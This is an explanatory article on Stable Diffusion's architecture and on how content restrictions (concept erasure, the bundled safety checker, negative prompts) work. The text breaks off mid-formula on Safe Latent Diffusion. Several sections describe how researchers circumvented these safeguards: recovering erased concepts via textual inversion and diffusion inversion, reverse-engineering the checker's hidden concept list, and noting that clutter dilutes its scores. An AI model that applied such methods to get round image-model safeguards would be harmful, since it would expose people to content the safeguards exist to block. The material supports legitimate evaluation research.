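# Stable Diffusion's content restrictions and what they leave in the model

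## How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, programs that produce a picture to match a written description (the prompt). The CompVis group at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed the first version, which came out in August 2022. Another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power and has released the later versions. Stable Diffusion's developers published the weights, the roughly one billion learned numbers that determine what the model draws, so people could run it at home on an ordinary graphics card. Rivals of the time, such as DALL-E and Midjourney, ran only on their owners' servers.

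A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a prompt or withhold a picture. Stable Diffusion's makers gave up that control over every copy they released. They and outside researchers have tried other ways to stop the model from drawing sexual, violent or copyrighted content, and much of the argument about those attempts is about whether they remove an ability or only hide it. Settling that requires some knowledge of how the model works, so this section follows version 1 as it turns a harmless prompt, "a bicycle in front of a church", into a picture.

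### Words in, pixels out

Stable Diffusion needs three networks to generate a picture: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats them as independent components.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position, with similar meanings close together. Version 1 uses the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and the encoder stays fixed, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The output for every prompt is 77 rows of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), a walkthrough by a company that hosts the model's files. Each row corresponds to one token position, and padding fills the rows that a short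 prompt leaves empty. The encoder mixes each token with the ones before it, so the row for "church" also depends on the words that precede it.

The program then fills a grid with random numbers. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid is 64 by 64, with four numbers (channels) in each cell. The grid is a point in the model's latent space, the compressed numerical form in which Stable Diffusion generates images. A colour image of that size holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, 48 times as many as the grid's 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384.

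The compression comes from an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that shrinks a picture to the small grid and a decoder network that rebuilds the picture from it. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) explained that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail nobody can see, and that a model working on raw pixels spends computation on all of them. They compared compression factors from 1 (none) to 32 along each side of the image. Light compression made training slow, while the heaviest lost detail, which limited the quality of the final picture. Factors from 4 to 16 balanced speed and quality reasonably well, and version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses 8. The autoencoder compresses images without using captions, so the same one can serve many different models. The link between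 the word "church" and the look of a church must therefore be in the text encoder and the denoising network.

That denoising network is a U-Net, a design that narrows the grid to a coarser resolution and then widens it again. During training the makers take a captioned image, encode it into latent space, add a random amount of noise and have the U-Net predict the noise. Training lowers the average squared error:

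$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy grid at noise level $t$, $\tau(y)$ stands for the embeddings of the caption $y$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over images, noise and noise levels. A caption lowers the error because noise is easier to identify when the network has been told that the image shows, for example, a church, so the U-Net learns to connect words with shapes.

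To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise in the grid, and a fixed formula (the scheduler) uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner grid. The program repeats this step about 50 times, then the decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass. When Hugging Face cut the steps to 15, a picture of an astronaut on a horse kept its structure, but the suit and the horse came out malformed.

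### Cross-attention, where the text meets the image

The prompt influences the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths of the network. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's working version of the noisy grid, with one row for each position in the image, and the three $W$ matrices hold learned weights. Each image position yields a query, and each token yields a key and a value. The layer multiplies a position's query with every key, which gives one matching score per token. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then blends the tokens' values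 in those proportions and passes the blend on.

Suppose "church" gets a weight of 0.7 and "bicycle" 0.1 at some position in the upper half of the picture. The output there consists mostly of the value for "church". The key matrix $W_K$ helps determine where in the picture a word takes effect, and the value matrix $W_V$ determines what the word contributes there. Both matrices act only on the text embeddings, so editing them can change how the model responds to a word without altering the layers that handle shape and texture.

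Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, tested this division by generating a picture from one prompt, then reusing its attention weights with the values from a changed prompt. A lemon cake turned into other cakes with the same layout, whereas the same random start without the reused weights gave an unrelated composition. But when they changed a bicycle to a car in the prompt and kept the old weights through every step, the "car" came out as a bicycle, so the weights carry shape as well as place. They also found that the structure of an image settles in the early steps.

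Their experiments used Google's Imagen. Stable Diffusion uses the same mechanism up to the XL version, for which *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) plots the attention maps of the prompt "car". Version 3 replaced this design. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that processes text and image tokens in one joint attention operation, where each can influence the other, and that has 16 channels per cell instead of four. Editing methods that rely on separate text-only matrices do not automatically work on version 3.

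### Classifier-free guidance

A U-Net that simply follows its training tends to match the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At every step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. In the form that Stable Diffusion uses, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) also gives:

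$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$ is the noise prediction for the empty text, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ is the prediction for the prompt $c$, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The scheduler uses the result, $\tilde\epsilon$. At $s=1$ the empty-text terms cancel, leaving only the prediction for the prompt. Hugging Face's default is 7.5. If the predictions for one number in the grid are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well above both predictions.

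Guidance works only if the network also trains without captions, so the developers blanked the caption for 10% of the training examples in the later rounds of version 1. On a standard set of captioned photographs, guidance roughly halved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' model, from 23.31 to 12.63. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. However, stronger guidance makes pictures for the same prompt more alike.

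Ho and Salimans show that if both predictions were exact, the bracketed term in the formula would point along the gradient of an implicit classifier, which scores how likely the prompt is given the noisy grid. Real networks only approximate this. Still, a model that can draw a church also supplies, at each step, a direction towards churches, and a program can reverse that direction as easily as amplify it.

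### Three things that go by the name "latent space"

Writers on image generators use the term "latent space" loosely, but in latent diffusion it means the compressed image space, a 64 by 64 grid with four channels. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) says this space preserves spatial and semantic information. A space can preserve information without arranging it by meaning. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) cites a comparison in which the arrangement of colours mirrored human perception in StyleGAN, an older kind of generator, but not in diffusion models.

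Some papers use "latent space" to mean the U-Net's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. These look better organised. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes "h-space", the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point. Adding the same direction there has the same effect on different images, a larger step gives a stronger effect, and several directions can be combined by adding them together. The activations differ at each denoising step, so there is no single place to look for a concept.

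CLIP's embedding space is something else again, since it holds whole texts and whole pictures side by side. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a text encoder and an image encoder together on 400 million captioned images. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it for all the wrong pairings in the same batch. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

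$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. A photograph of a church should score higher with "a photo of a church" than with "a photo of a bicycle".

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, but it does not generate images in this shared space. The U-Net receives the 77 separate rows, whereas CLIP condenses a text into one vector before comparing it with an image.

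### Fine-tuning and open weights

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a new, usually much smaller, dataset. Hobbyists fine-tune Stable Diffusion to teach it a drawing style or a character, and researchers use the same procedure to stop it from drawing certain things.

Full fine-tuning can shift every weight and produces another file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way for language models, which users of image models took up. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it:

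$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is small. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-4 correction to it needs only 8,000. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone with the base model can add such a correction, subtract it to recover the original weights, or swap it for another. People can therefore share new abilities as small files, separately from the model.

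The licence for version 1 lets people download the weights, redistribute them and use them commercially, provided they do not deliberately produce illegal or harmful content and they pass on the same terms. Nothing in the files enforces these legal conditions, and the makers cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. The text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder come in separate folders, and anyone who has them can replace any one of them, read the activations or train the weights further.

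### Where a restriction can act

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts the known methods by the stage at which they intervene, and there are four:

- **Training data:** the makers remove unwanted images before training, so that the U-Net has fewer examples to learn from.
- **Weights:** someone edits or fine-tunes the trained model until it stops drawing the concept.
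- **Generation:** the program blocks certain words or steers the denoising away from a concept, for instance by reversing guidance.
- **Finished image:** a filter inspects the picture, as the safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion does when it blacks out images it judges sexual.

Steering and filters are part of the code around the weights, and people who run their own copy can leave that code out. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) gives this as a reason to edit the weights themselves, arguing that makers could then distribute them safely without a filter.

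Data filters, image filters and most experiments on restricted models depend on a detector, a program that scores an image for the presence of a concept. CLIP can serve as one without extra training. It embeds the image and phrases such as "a photo of a church" and "a photo of a bicycle", then turns the cosine similarities between the image and each phrase into probabilities. Other detectors learn from labelled examples. YOLO, a common object detector, draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1.

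A score becomes a yes or no only through a threshold, which somebody has to choose. For one round of training, CompVis kept images with an estimated aesthetic score above 5.0 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. *DSS* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, uses a pair of thresholds for each kind of content:

| Content | Detector | Score that counts as present before erasure | Score that counts as gone afterwards |
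|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | YOLO confidence | above 0.9 | below 0.5 |
| Artistic styles | CLIP similarity | above 0.85 | below 0.5 |
| Unsafe images | Q16, a classifier for inappropriate pictures | above 0.8 | below 0.5 |

The 0.5 cut-offs in different rows are not equivalent, because a cosine similarity is not a probability and each detector has its own scale. Under the 0.5 rule, a blurred or half-hidden bicycle that YOLO scores at 0.4 counts as successfully removed, even if a person would recognise it at once. A lower cut-off would catch more of these leftovers but raise more false alarms.

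## What it means for a model to contain a concept

A detector score describes one finished picture, so it doesn't by itself show whether the model can still draw a church. People have argued that a model lacks the concept because a church is missing from its pictures, or that it still contains the concept because a church was recovered, but both arguments have a gap.

### A word, a concept and a training image

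A prompt can describe a church without using the word "church". In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a yellow fruit that monkeys love", which describes a banana without naming it. They also added random noise to a prompt's embedding and found that the model still drew the concept with high probability. A concept's name is therefore only one of many inputs that lead to the same content.

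A concept is a kind of content, such as churches, that a model can draw in settings no training image showed, whereas a training image is one particular file. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by behaviour. A model memorises when it reproduces a specific training image, and it imitates when a person or style stays recognisable across different prompts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to forgetting. By its definitions, a model has forgotten an image of a church if it is not reasonably likely to produce that image, and has forgotten the concept if it is not reasonably likely to produce any picture of any church.

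*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, separates observed information, which training presents to the model directly, from latent information, which the model derives from patterns across the data. It treats "Spiderman" or an artistic style as a complex combination of the two. The distinction matters for deletion because anyone with the dataset can find a photograph and delete it, but neither the dataset nor the weights contain an entry for "church" that someone could delete in the same way.

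### Five conditions a concept can be in

Suppose a user types "a church" and gets no church. At least five different situations would explain it.

| Condition | What happens to the request | What the weights hold |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked after drawing | The model draws a church and a filter withholds the picture | Everything they held before |
| Steered away from | The program pushes each denoising step away from churches | Everything they held before |
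| Suppressed by an edit | Changed weights turn the word towards something else | Possibly most of what they held before |
| Removed | The model has lost the information needed to draw a church | Nothing specific to churches |
| Never learned | The training data showed too few churches | Nothing specific to churches |

Blocking and steering clearly leave a concept in the model, since neither changes the weights. People disagree about whether a given edit to the weights has suppressed a concept or removed it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes avoidance, where the model still contains the concept but generation is directed away from it, from destruction, where the model becomes less likely to generate the concept at all. The paper does not treat the distinction as absolute, because some edits looked like destruction under one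 probe and avoidance under another.

To judge whether something has been removed from a model, researchers usually compare the model with one retrained from scratch without the offending data, often called the "gold standard". Retraining guarantees that the deleted images had no influence on the new weights, but the new model may still be able to draw what those images showed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse pictures, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data include personal photographs from places like Disney World.

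Whether a model has learned a concept is a matter of degree. Verma and colleagues collected several hundred artists' styles and famous faces, estimated how many training images showed each one, and had Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 generate each one 1,000 times. The likeness jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the kind of content. A style with 50 training images would fall below this threshold but might still have left some trace. The estimate compares different artists and assumes that the model learns equally much from each image. A direct experiment would vary the number of images for a single artist and retrain the model each time, which they estimate would cost roughly $10 million for one concept with 100,000 images.

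### What a missing church shows

If a model used to draw a church when a user typed the word and no longer does, that does not prove the concept is gone. It would be a fair test if a model without the concept failed visibly, such as by producing static or a blank canvas.

Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk" still tends to produce a coherent picture. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues note the same of an empty prompt. The U-Net denoises regardless of the text it receives, so the result still looks like an image. If an edit made "church" as meaningless to the model as "asdf hjasfk", the model might respond to the word with a landscape while retaining everything it had learned about steeples and arched windows.

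One would therefore expect a landscape without a church whether generation was steered away from churches, an edit cut off only the word, the concept was really removed, or the model was never trained on pictures of churches, so the image doesn't show which of these happened. It does show that the concept is suppressed, which may be enough for someone who only wants ordinary requests to stop working. Trying more phrasings helps a little, since each one that fails to produce a church makes it less plausible that only the word was cut off, but no list of prompts covers everything a person could type.

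### What a recovered church shows

Now suppose that someone finds an input that does make the edited model draw a church. The usual argument for retention then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some input makes the edited model draw a church, with no change to its weights.
2. That input does not itself carry the church.
3. So the model retains the concept.

The reasoning relies on a sensible principle, that whatever appears in a picture came from the input, the weights or luck. Repeating the test rules out luck. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) found inputs that made models produce supposedly erased concepts for all seven erasure methods they examined, so the concepts can still be produced. Whether the models retained them depends almost entirely on whether the input itself supplied the information needed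 to draw, say, a church.

An input carries a concept, in the sense used here, only if it contains information about how the thing looks. The word "church" refers to churches but doesn't describe their appearance, so a person who had never seen one could not draw it from the word alone. If an ordinary paraphrase such as "the building where a village holds its Sunday service" makes the model produce a steeple and arched windows, their appearance must have come from the weights. An input computed from photographs of churches could itself contain that information, so the same result would not show that it came from the weights.

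Textual inversion is the best-known way of computing one. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, invented it so that people could put their own belongings into generated pictures. The user supplies three to five photographs of, say, a favourite teapot. The method adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and searches for the embedding $v$ that makes this word describe the teapot:

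$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y_v))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $y_v$ is a neutral sentence such as "a photo of S", with $v$ used as the embedding of S, and $z_t$ is a noisy version of one of the photographs. The rest is the ordinary training error. All the weights stay frozen, and only $v$ changes, over about 5,000 steps, to reduce the error in predicting the noise in the photographs. The user can then write "an oil painting of S". Gal and colleagues found that a single embedding captured details, like the colours on a teapot, that human captions of up to 30 words did not convey.

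The model had presumably never seen that particular teapot, so the embedding must carry at least part of the object. Drawing something through a learned word therefore doesn't prove that the weights already contained it. The model still contributes what teapots generally look like and how light falls on glaze. With an edited model, the picture alone doesn't show how much comes from the embedding and how much from the weights. The embedding might point to an intact concept of churches, or it might describe the steeple and the arches while the weights add stone and sky.

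The starting noise can carry even more information. Diffusion inversion encodes a finished picture into latent space and runs the denoising backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. That noise is exactly as large as the compressed picture, so it has room for everything the decoder needs. Rusanovsky and colleagues used inversion to make edited models redraw pictures of concepts they were supposed to have lost. They also cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and had a model that could not draw churches from ordinary prompts invert and redraw the result. The reconstruction was poor, but once they had put the patches back in order, its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, though a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Models aren't trained on shuffled churches, so the arrangement of the patches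 must have come from the noise.

Partial pictures raise the same problem in a milder form. Lu and colleagues gave edited models either an image with a hole to fill or an unfinished image that the unedited model had worked on for 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. An image's layout settles early, so even five steps can supply much of it. In the test with the hole, the classifier also judged the whole image, including the part the researchers had supplied.

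### Controls

None of this makes the probes useless, but a recovered church means little without something to compare it with.

The most direct comparison is with a model that never learned the concept. If the same search, with the same effort, also gets a church out of that model, the input supplied the church. Pham, Marshall and colleagues ran a small version of this control by training one model on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except zero. Textual inversion of a zero worked worse on the second. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it also worked much better for the film characters Sonic and Miles Morales than for Gwen Stacy or Spider-Man 2099. They found many duplicate pictures of the first two in LAION-5B (a web-scraped image collection), few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. This is evidence that the search relies on what the weights hold, but they showed it through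 sample pictures rather than a measured gap, and a worse result does not establish that the search fails without the concept. The proper control for churches would be a second Stable Diffusion trained the same way but without churches, and the cost of training such a model is one reason people edit weights instead.

Probes that interfere with the network's activations need a different check, because any large enough disturbance might bring the erased concept back. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared the original model's response to matched prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a dog in the same scene. They then picked 30 features whose response had weakened after the edit and added the original model's values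 back into the edited model. As a control, they added values of matched strength to randomly chosen features. Across 67 combinations of concept and editing method, a detector found the target concept in an average of 40% of test images with the chosen features, 4% with features for some other concept and 2% with random features.

That rules out the possibility that any disturbance to the model would bring cats back, but the chosen direction may still be supplying information about cats. It was derived from the original model's response to cats, while a random direction contains no such information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that their directions could bring out a concept even when the prompt did not mention it, and they do not settle how much information about the target survived the edit. Adding the same direction to a model that never learned cats would be a better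 test, although two separately trained models may not represent the same concept with the same direction.

A further check is whether an input transfers to new scenes and new starting noise. An input that encodes one photograph will reproduce that photograph, whereas one that reaches a concept should produce different churches. The embeddings that Pham, Marshall and colleagues learned passed this test, and they also worked in the unedited model. But an embedding for the teapot would pass too, since its owner can put the teapot on a beach or into an oil painting. Transfer therefore shows that an input does more than encode one image, but not whether the weights retained the concept or the input described it in enough detail. It also matters whether both the scenes and the noise are new. Shi and colleagues tested on new scenes but reused the random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise.

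The last control asks how probable the input is. If a church appears only from starting noise that random sampling would practically never produce, its appearance says little about normal use. Rusanovsky and colleagues scored each grid $z$ by its negative log-likelihood, which for $n=16{,}384$ independent standard normal numbers is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2+\tfrac n2\ln 2\pi$$

Nearly all random grids score within 300 of 23,250. The grid for the intact church scored about 23,050, within that range, and the grid for the shuffled one scored 23,890, far outside it. To compare whole sets of pictures, the researchers divided the distance between the erased concept's scores and those of random noise by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the model treats the erased concept like anything else, and many edited models had ratios close to that of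 the unedited one.

But the formula depends only on $\lVert z\rVert$, the overall size of the numbers, and not on how they are arranged, so a grid with a picture hidden in its pattern scores the same as pure noise of the same size. A normal score removes one reason for suspicion, but the grid may still contain the picture. The check is easier to interpret for text, because a short sentence that people might actually type is a probable input and can hold few details of a building. Producing the church from a plain paraphrase is therefore better evidence that the model retained it than producing it from an optimised grid, even if the grid gives a sharper image.

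### Where a concept ends

So far the argument has assumed that everyone agrees on what counts as a church. For many concepts the boundary is much less clear.

A model that has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra may well draw a passable zebra when prompted for "a horse with black and white stripes", by recombining parts it can already draw. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes diffusion models that do this on simple synthetic images, where the success rate for a combination is the product of the success rates for its parts. If a model gets each of two parts right half the time, it gets the combination right a quarter of the time; at 90% each, it succeeds 81% of the time. The model that never saw a zebra therefore holds most of the information needed to draw one. It lacks details like the upright mane and the link between the name and the image, but the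 prompt makes the name unnecessary by describing which parts to combine.

This limits what removal can achieve. Even a perfect edit against zebras leaves horses and stripes in the model, so a good description could still produce a zebra-like picture. Removing the component concepts as well soon becomes destructive. Bogen and colleagues remark that removing everything about comic books, spiders, red and blue and the human form might well stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, but would also remove a great deal that nobody meant to lose.

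Artistic styles overlap. Lu and colleagues say they do not know whether an ideal edit against Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch, or whether erasing Munch should affect Van Gogh. Both painted swirling skies in visible strokes. A model that keeps Munch can therefore still produce some of Van Gogh's style, and a probe that turns up a swirling sky may not have found anything the edit was supposed to remove. Testers have to decide beforehand which pictures count as evidence of the erased style. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the edits it covers blocked the target and its close variants but worked less and less well on more distant ones, where even two of the better methods let through about one in four.

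Nudity is harder still, because its parts appear throughout ordinary pictures. A model that can draw swimmers, athletes and marble statues can already draw much of a nude figure. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same kind of overlap between "man" and "woman", which share faces and bodies, so that erasing one damages the other. Removing nudity completely, so that the weights no longer hold the information, would also remove a good deal of human anatomy and make the model worse at drawing clothed people. Makers who want people but no nudity are therefore trying to make nudity hard to produce rather than absent from the model. A nude recovered from an edited model does not prove that the edit did nothing. A fair test would compare the edited model with one trained on plenty of pictures of people but no nudes.

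Pham, Nguyen and colleagues draw a general conclusion from cases like these. A concept, they argue, is spread over many phrasings and contexts, and a keyword is only a "narrow point estimate" of it. They use the idea to improve edits, by working against a concept in many everyday contexts at once. It applies to testing as well, and to pictures as much as to prompts, since churches range from cathedrals to roadside chapels. One can then replace the yes-or-no question with an average,

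$$R=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Y}\left[\Pr(\text{the picture shows the concept}\mid y)\right]$$

where $Y$ is the range of phrasings that matter. Suppose that 80% of requests for a church use the word and 20% describe the building some other way. An edit that stops all the former and none of the latter brings $R$ down from nearly 1 to 0.2, while a test with the word alone records 0. $R$ measures how easily people can reach the concept and not how much of it the weights retain, and it depends on someone's choice of $Y$ and of the pictures that count as churches.

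## Restrictions that leave the weights unchanged

Output filters and steering do not change the weights, so nobody disputes that the restricted concepts are still in the model. The open questions are how much content these restrictions keep out of the generated images and who decides whether they run.

### The safety checker

Stability AI's August 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a safety classifier included with the software by default. This safety checker was undocumented, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what it does from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). They also noticed that the developers had added it only three days before the public release, when researchers already had the model.

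The checker starts work after the decoder has produced a picture. It runs the picture through CLIP's image encoder, which condenses it into a single embedding $v$ of 768 numbers. It then compares $v$ with 17 stored embeddings, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each of which CLIP's text encoder made from a word or short phrase. The user gets a black image if

$$\cos(v,c_i)>\theta_i-a\quad\text{for at least one } i$$

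Each concept has its own threshold $\theta_i$, between 0.18 and 0.22. In CLIP, even a picture and a fitting caption have a fairly small cosine similarity, so these thresholds are not as low as they look. The adjustment $a$ is normally zero. The checker also stores three "special-care" embeddings, and if the picture exceeds the threshold for any of them, $a$ becomes 0.01, which makes all 17 tests slightly stricter. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) quotes the code for this adjustment.

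Suppose a picture scores 0.185 against a concept whose threshold is 0.19, and well below the thresholds for the other 16. The checker lets it through. If the picture also scores 0.21 against a special-care concept with a threshold of 0.20, the first threshold drops from 0.19 to 0.18. The score of 0.185 is now above it, and the checker blacks out the picture, because one match is enough however low the other 16 scores are.

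The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words and phrases through the same text encoder and looked for identical embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two, and a list later found in a little-known repository confirmed the result. All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three special-care concepts all described children. Nothing on the list covered violence or gore, and violent pictures passed, as did some sexually explicit ones. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) later found that the checker cut the share of sexual images on their test prompts from 71% to 16%, but that of violent images only from 30% to 25%.

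The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues prompted for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". Only the name changed, so the trigger must have been something CLIP associates with Trump. The checker also blocked some abstract images and Boykis's picture of dolphins.

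### One embedding for a whole picture

A longer list of concepts would have covered violence, but the checker would still have condensed everything in a picture into one embedding, so adding other things to a picture could lower a concept's score. In a simplified model of a similar checker for bicycles, each unrelated thing in a picture has its own unit vector, at right angles to the others, and the picture's embedding is the sum of these vectors. If a picture contains $m$ unrelated things and one is a bicycle, its cosine similarity to "bicycle" is $1/\sqrt m$. The score is 1 for a bicycle on its own, 0.5 when it is one of four things, and 0.25 when it is one of 16 things in a busy street.

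A threshold of 0.4 would miss the bicycle in the busy street. Lowering it to 0.2 would catch the bicycle but could also block a picture of a motorbike and three unrelated things. If the directions for "motorbike" and "bicycle" have a cosine of 0.6, that picture scores 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is higher than the street's score. Any threshold low enough to block the street would then block the motorbike too, so whoever sets it has to accept missed bicycles, false alarms or some of both.

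CLIP's real embeddings are less tidy, but Rando and colleagues observed the same dilution. They suggested cutting a picture into parts and checking each one, so that a bicycle in a corner gets its own score. This would raise the scores of small objects, but each extra part adds another chance of a false alarm. They also suggested retraining CLIP so that explicit content counts for more in the embedding.

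### The hidden list

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the words. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert added text to the version 1.4 model card saying that hiding the concepts makes the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The added text also describes the threshold for each concept as "hand-engineered".

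Rando and colleagues accepted the first reason but thought the harms of secrecy outweighed it. Developers building on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the checker ignored violence, so they had no reason to add another filter for it. A secret list can also hide censorship. The researchers cited an old rule in computer security that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

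Their argument is stronger. Secrecy did little to prevent reverse-engineering, since their search took about a minute on one graphics card. It wasn't needed to spare users either, because the developers could have written "sexual content only" on the model card without exposing anyone to explicit material. A user who replied to natolambert asked for roughly that, a broad hint of what the checker detects besides nudity, and it turned out to detect nothing else.

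### Negative prompts

Steering acts earlier, while the picture is still forming. Its simplest form is the negative prompt, a second text that describes what the user doesn't want. In classifier-free guidance it takes the place of the empty text:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_-)+s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_+)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_-)\right]$$

Here $c_+$ stands for the prompt and $c_-$ for the negative prompt. The difference that guidance exaggerates now points away from the unwanted content.

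In the earlier example of guidance, the U-Net predicted 0.20 for one number in the grid with the empty text and 0.30 with the prompt, and a guidance scale of 7.5 turned these into 0.95. Suppose the user adds "bicycle" as a negative prompt, and the U-Net's prediction for "bicycle" there is 0.35. The result is now 0.35 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.35) = −0.025, so the strong push towards whatever was forming there has almost vanished.

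Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when this cancellation happens. They followed the cross-attention maps of version 2 through 30 denoising steps. The attention for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was the negative prompt. The U-Net makes the two predictions separately and they are combined only by subtraction, so the negative prompt cannot attend to a face until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Across ten pairs of prompts and ten random starts, negative nouns had their strongest effect around the fifth step, while the effect of adjectives levelled off around the tenth.

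The delay explains some failures. In one picture, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between the fourth and seventh steps, and the plant disappeared. In another, it reached the right corner only at the eighth step, when the plant was nearly finished, and changed only some details.

Applying a negative prompt too early can add the object it is meant to remove. In some cases, a picture had no glasses without the negative prompt, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps added them. Ban and colleagues explain this with the example of a tower against an empty sky. Subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from a uniform background leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding one would. The U-Net's next predictions then build on the mark as the start of a tower, and since successive predictions tend to keep the same direction, the tower grows. Ban and colleagues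 removed objects more cleanly by switching the negative prompt on partway through, after the layout had formed but before the object was complete.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

A negative prompt changes the whole picture, including the parts that had nothing wrong with them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a more selective method. They keep the empty-text prediction and add a third one, for a text $c_S$ that describes the unwanted content:

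$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\right]$$

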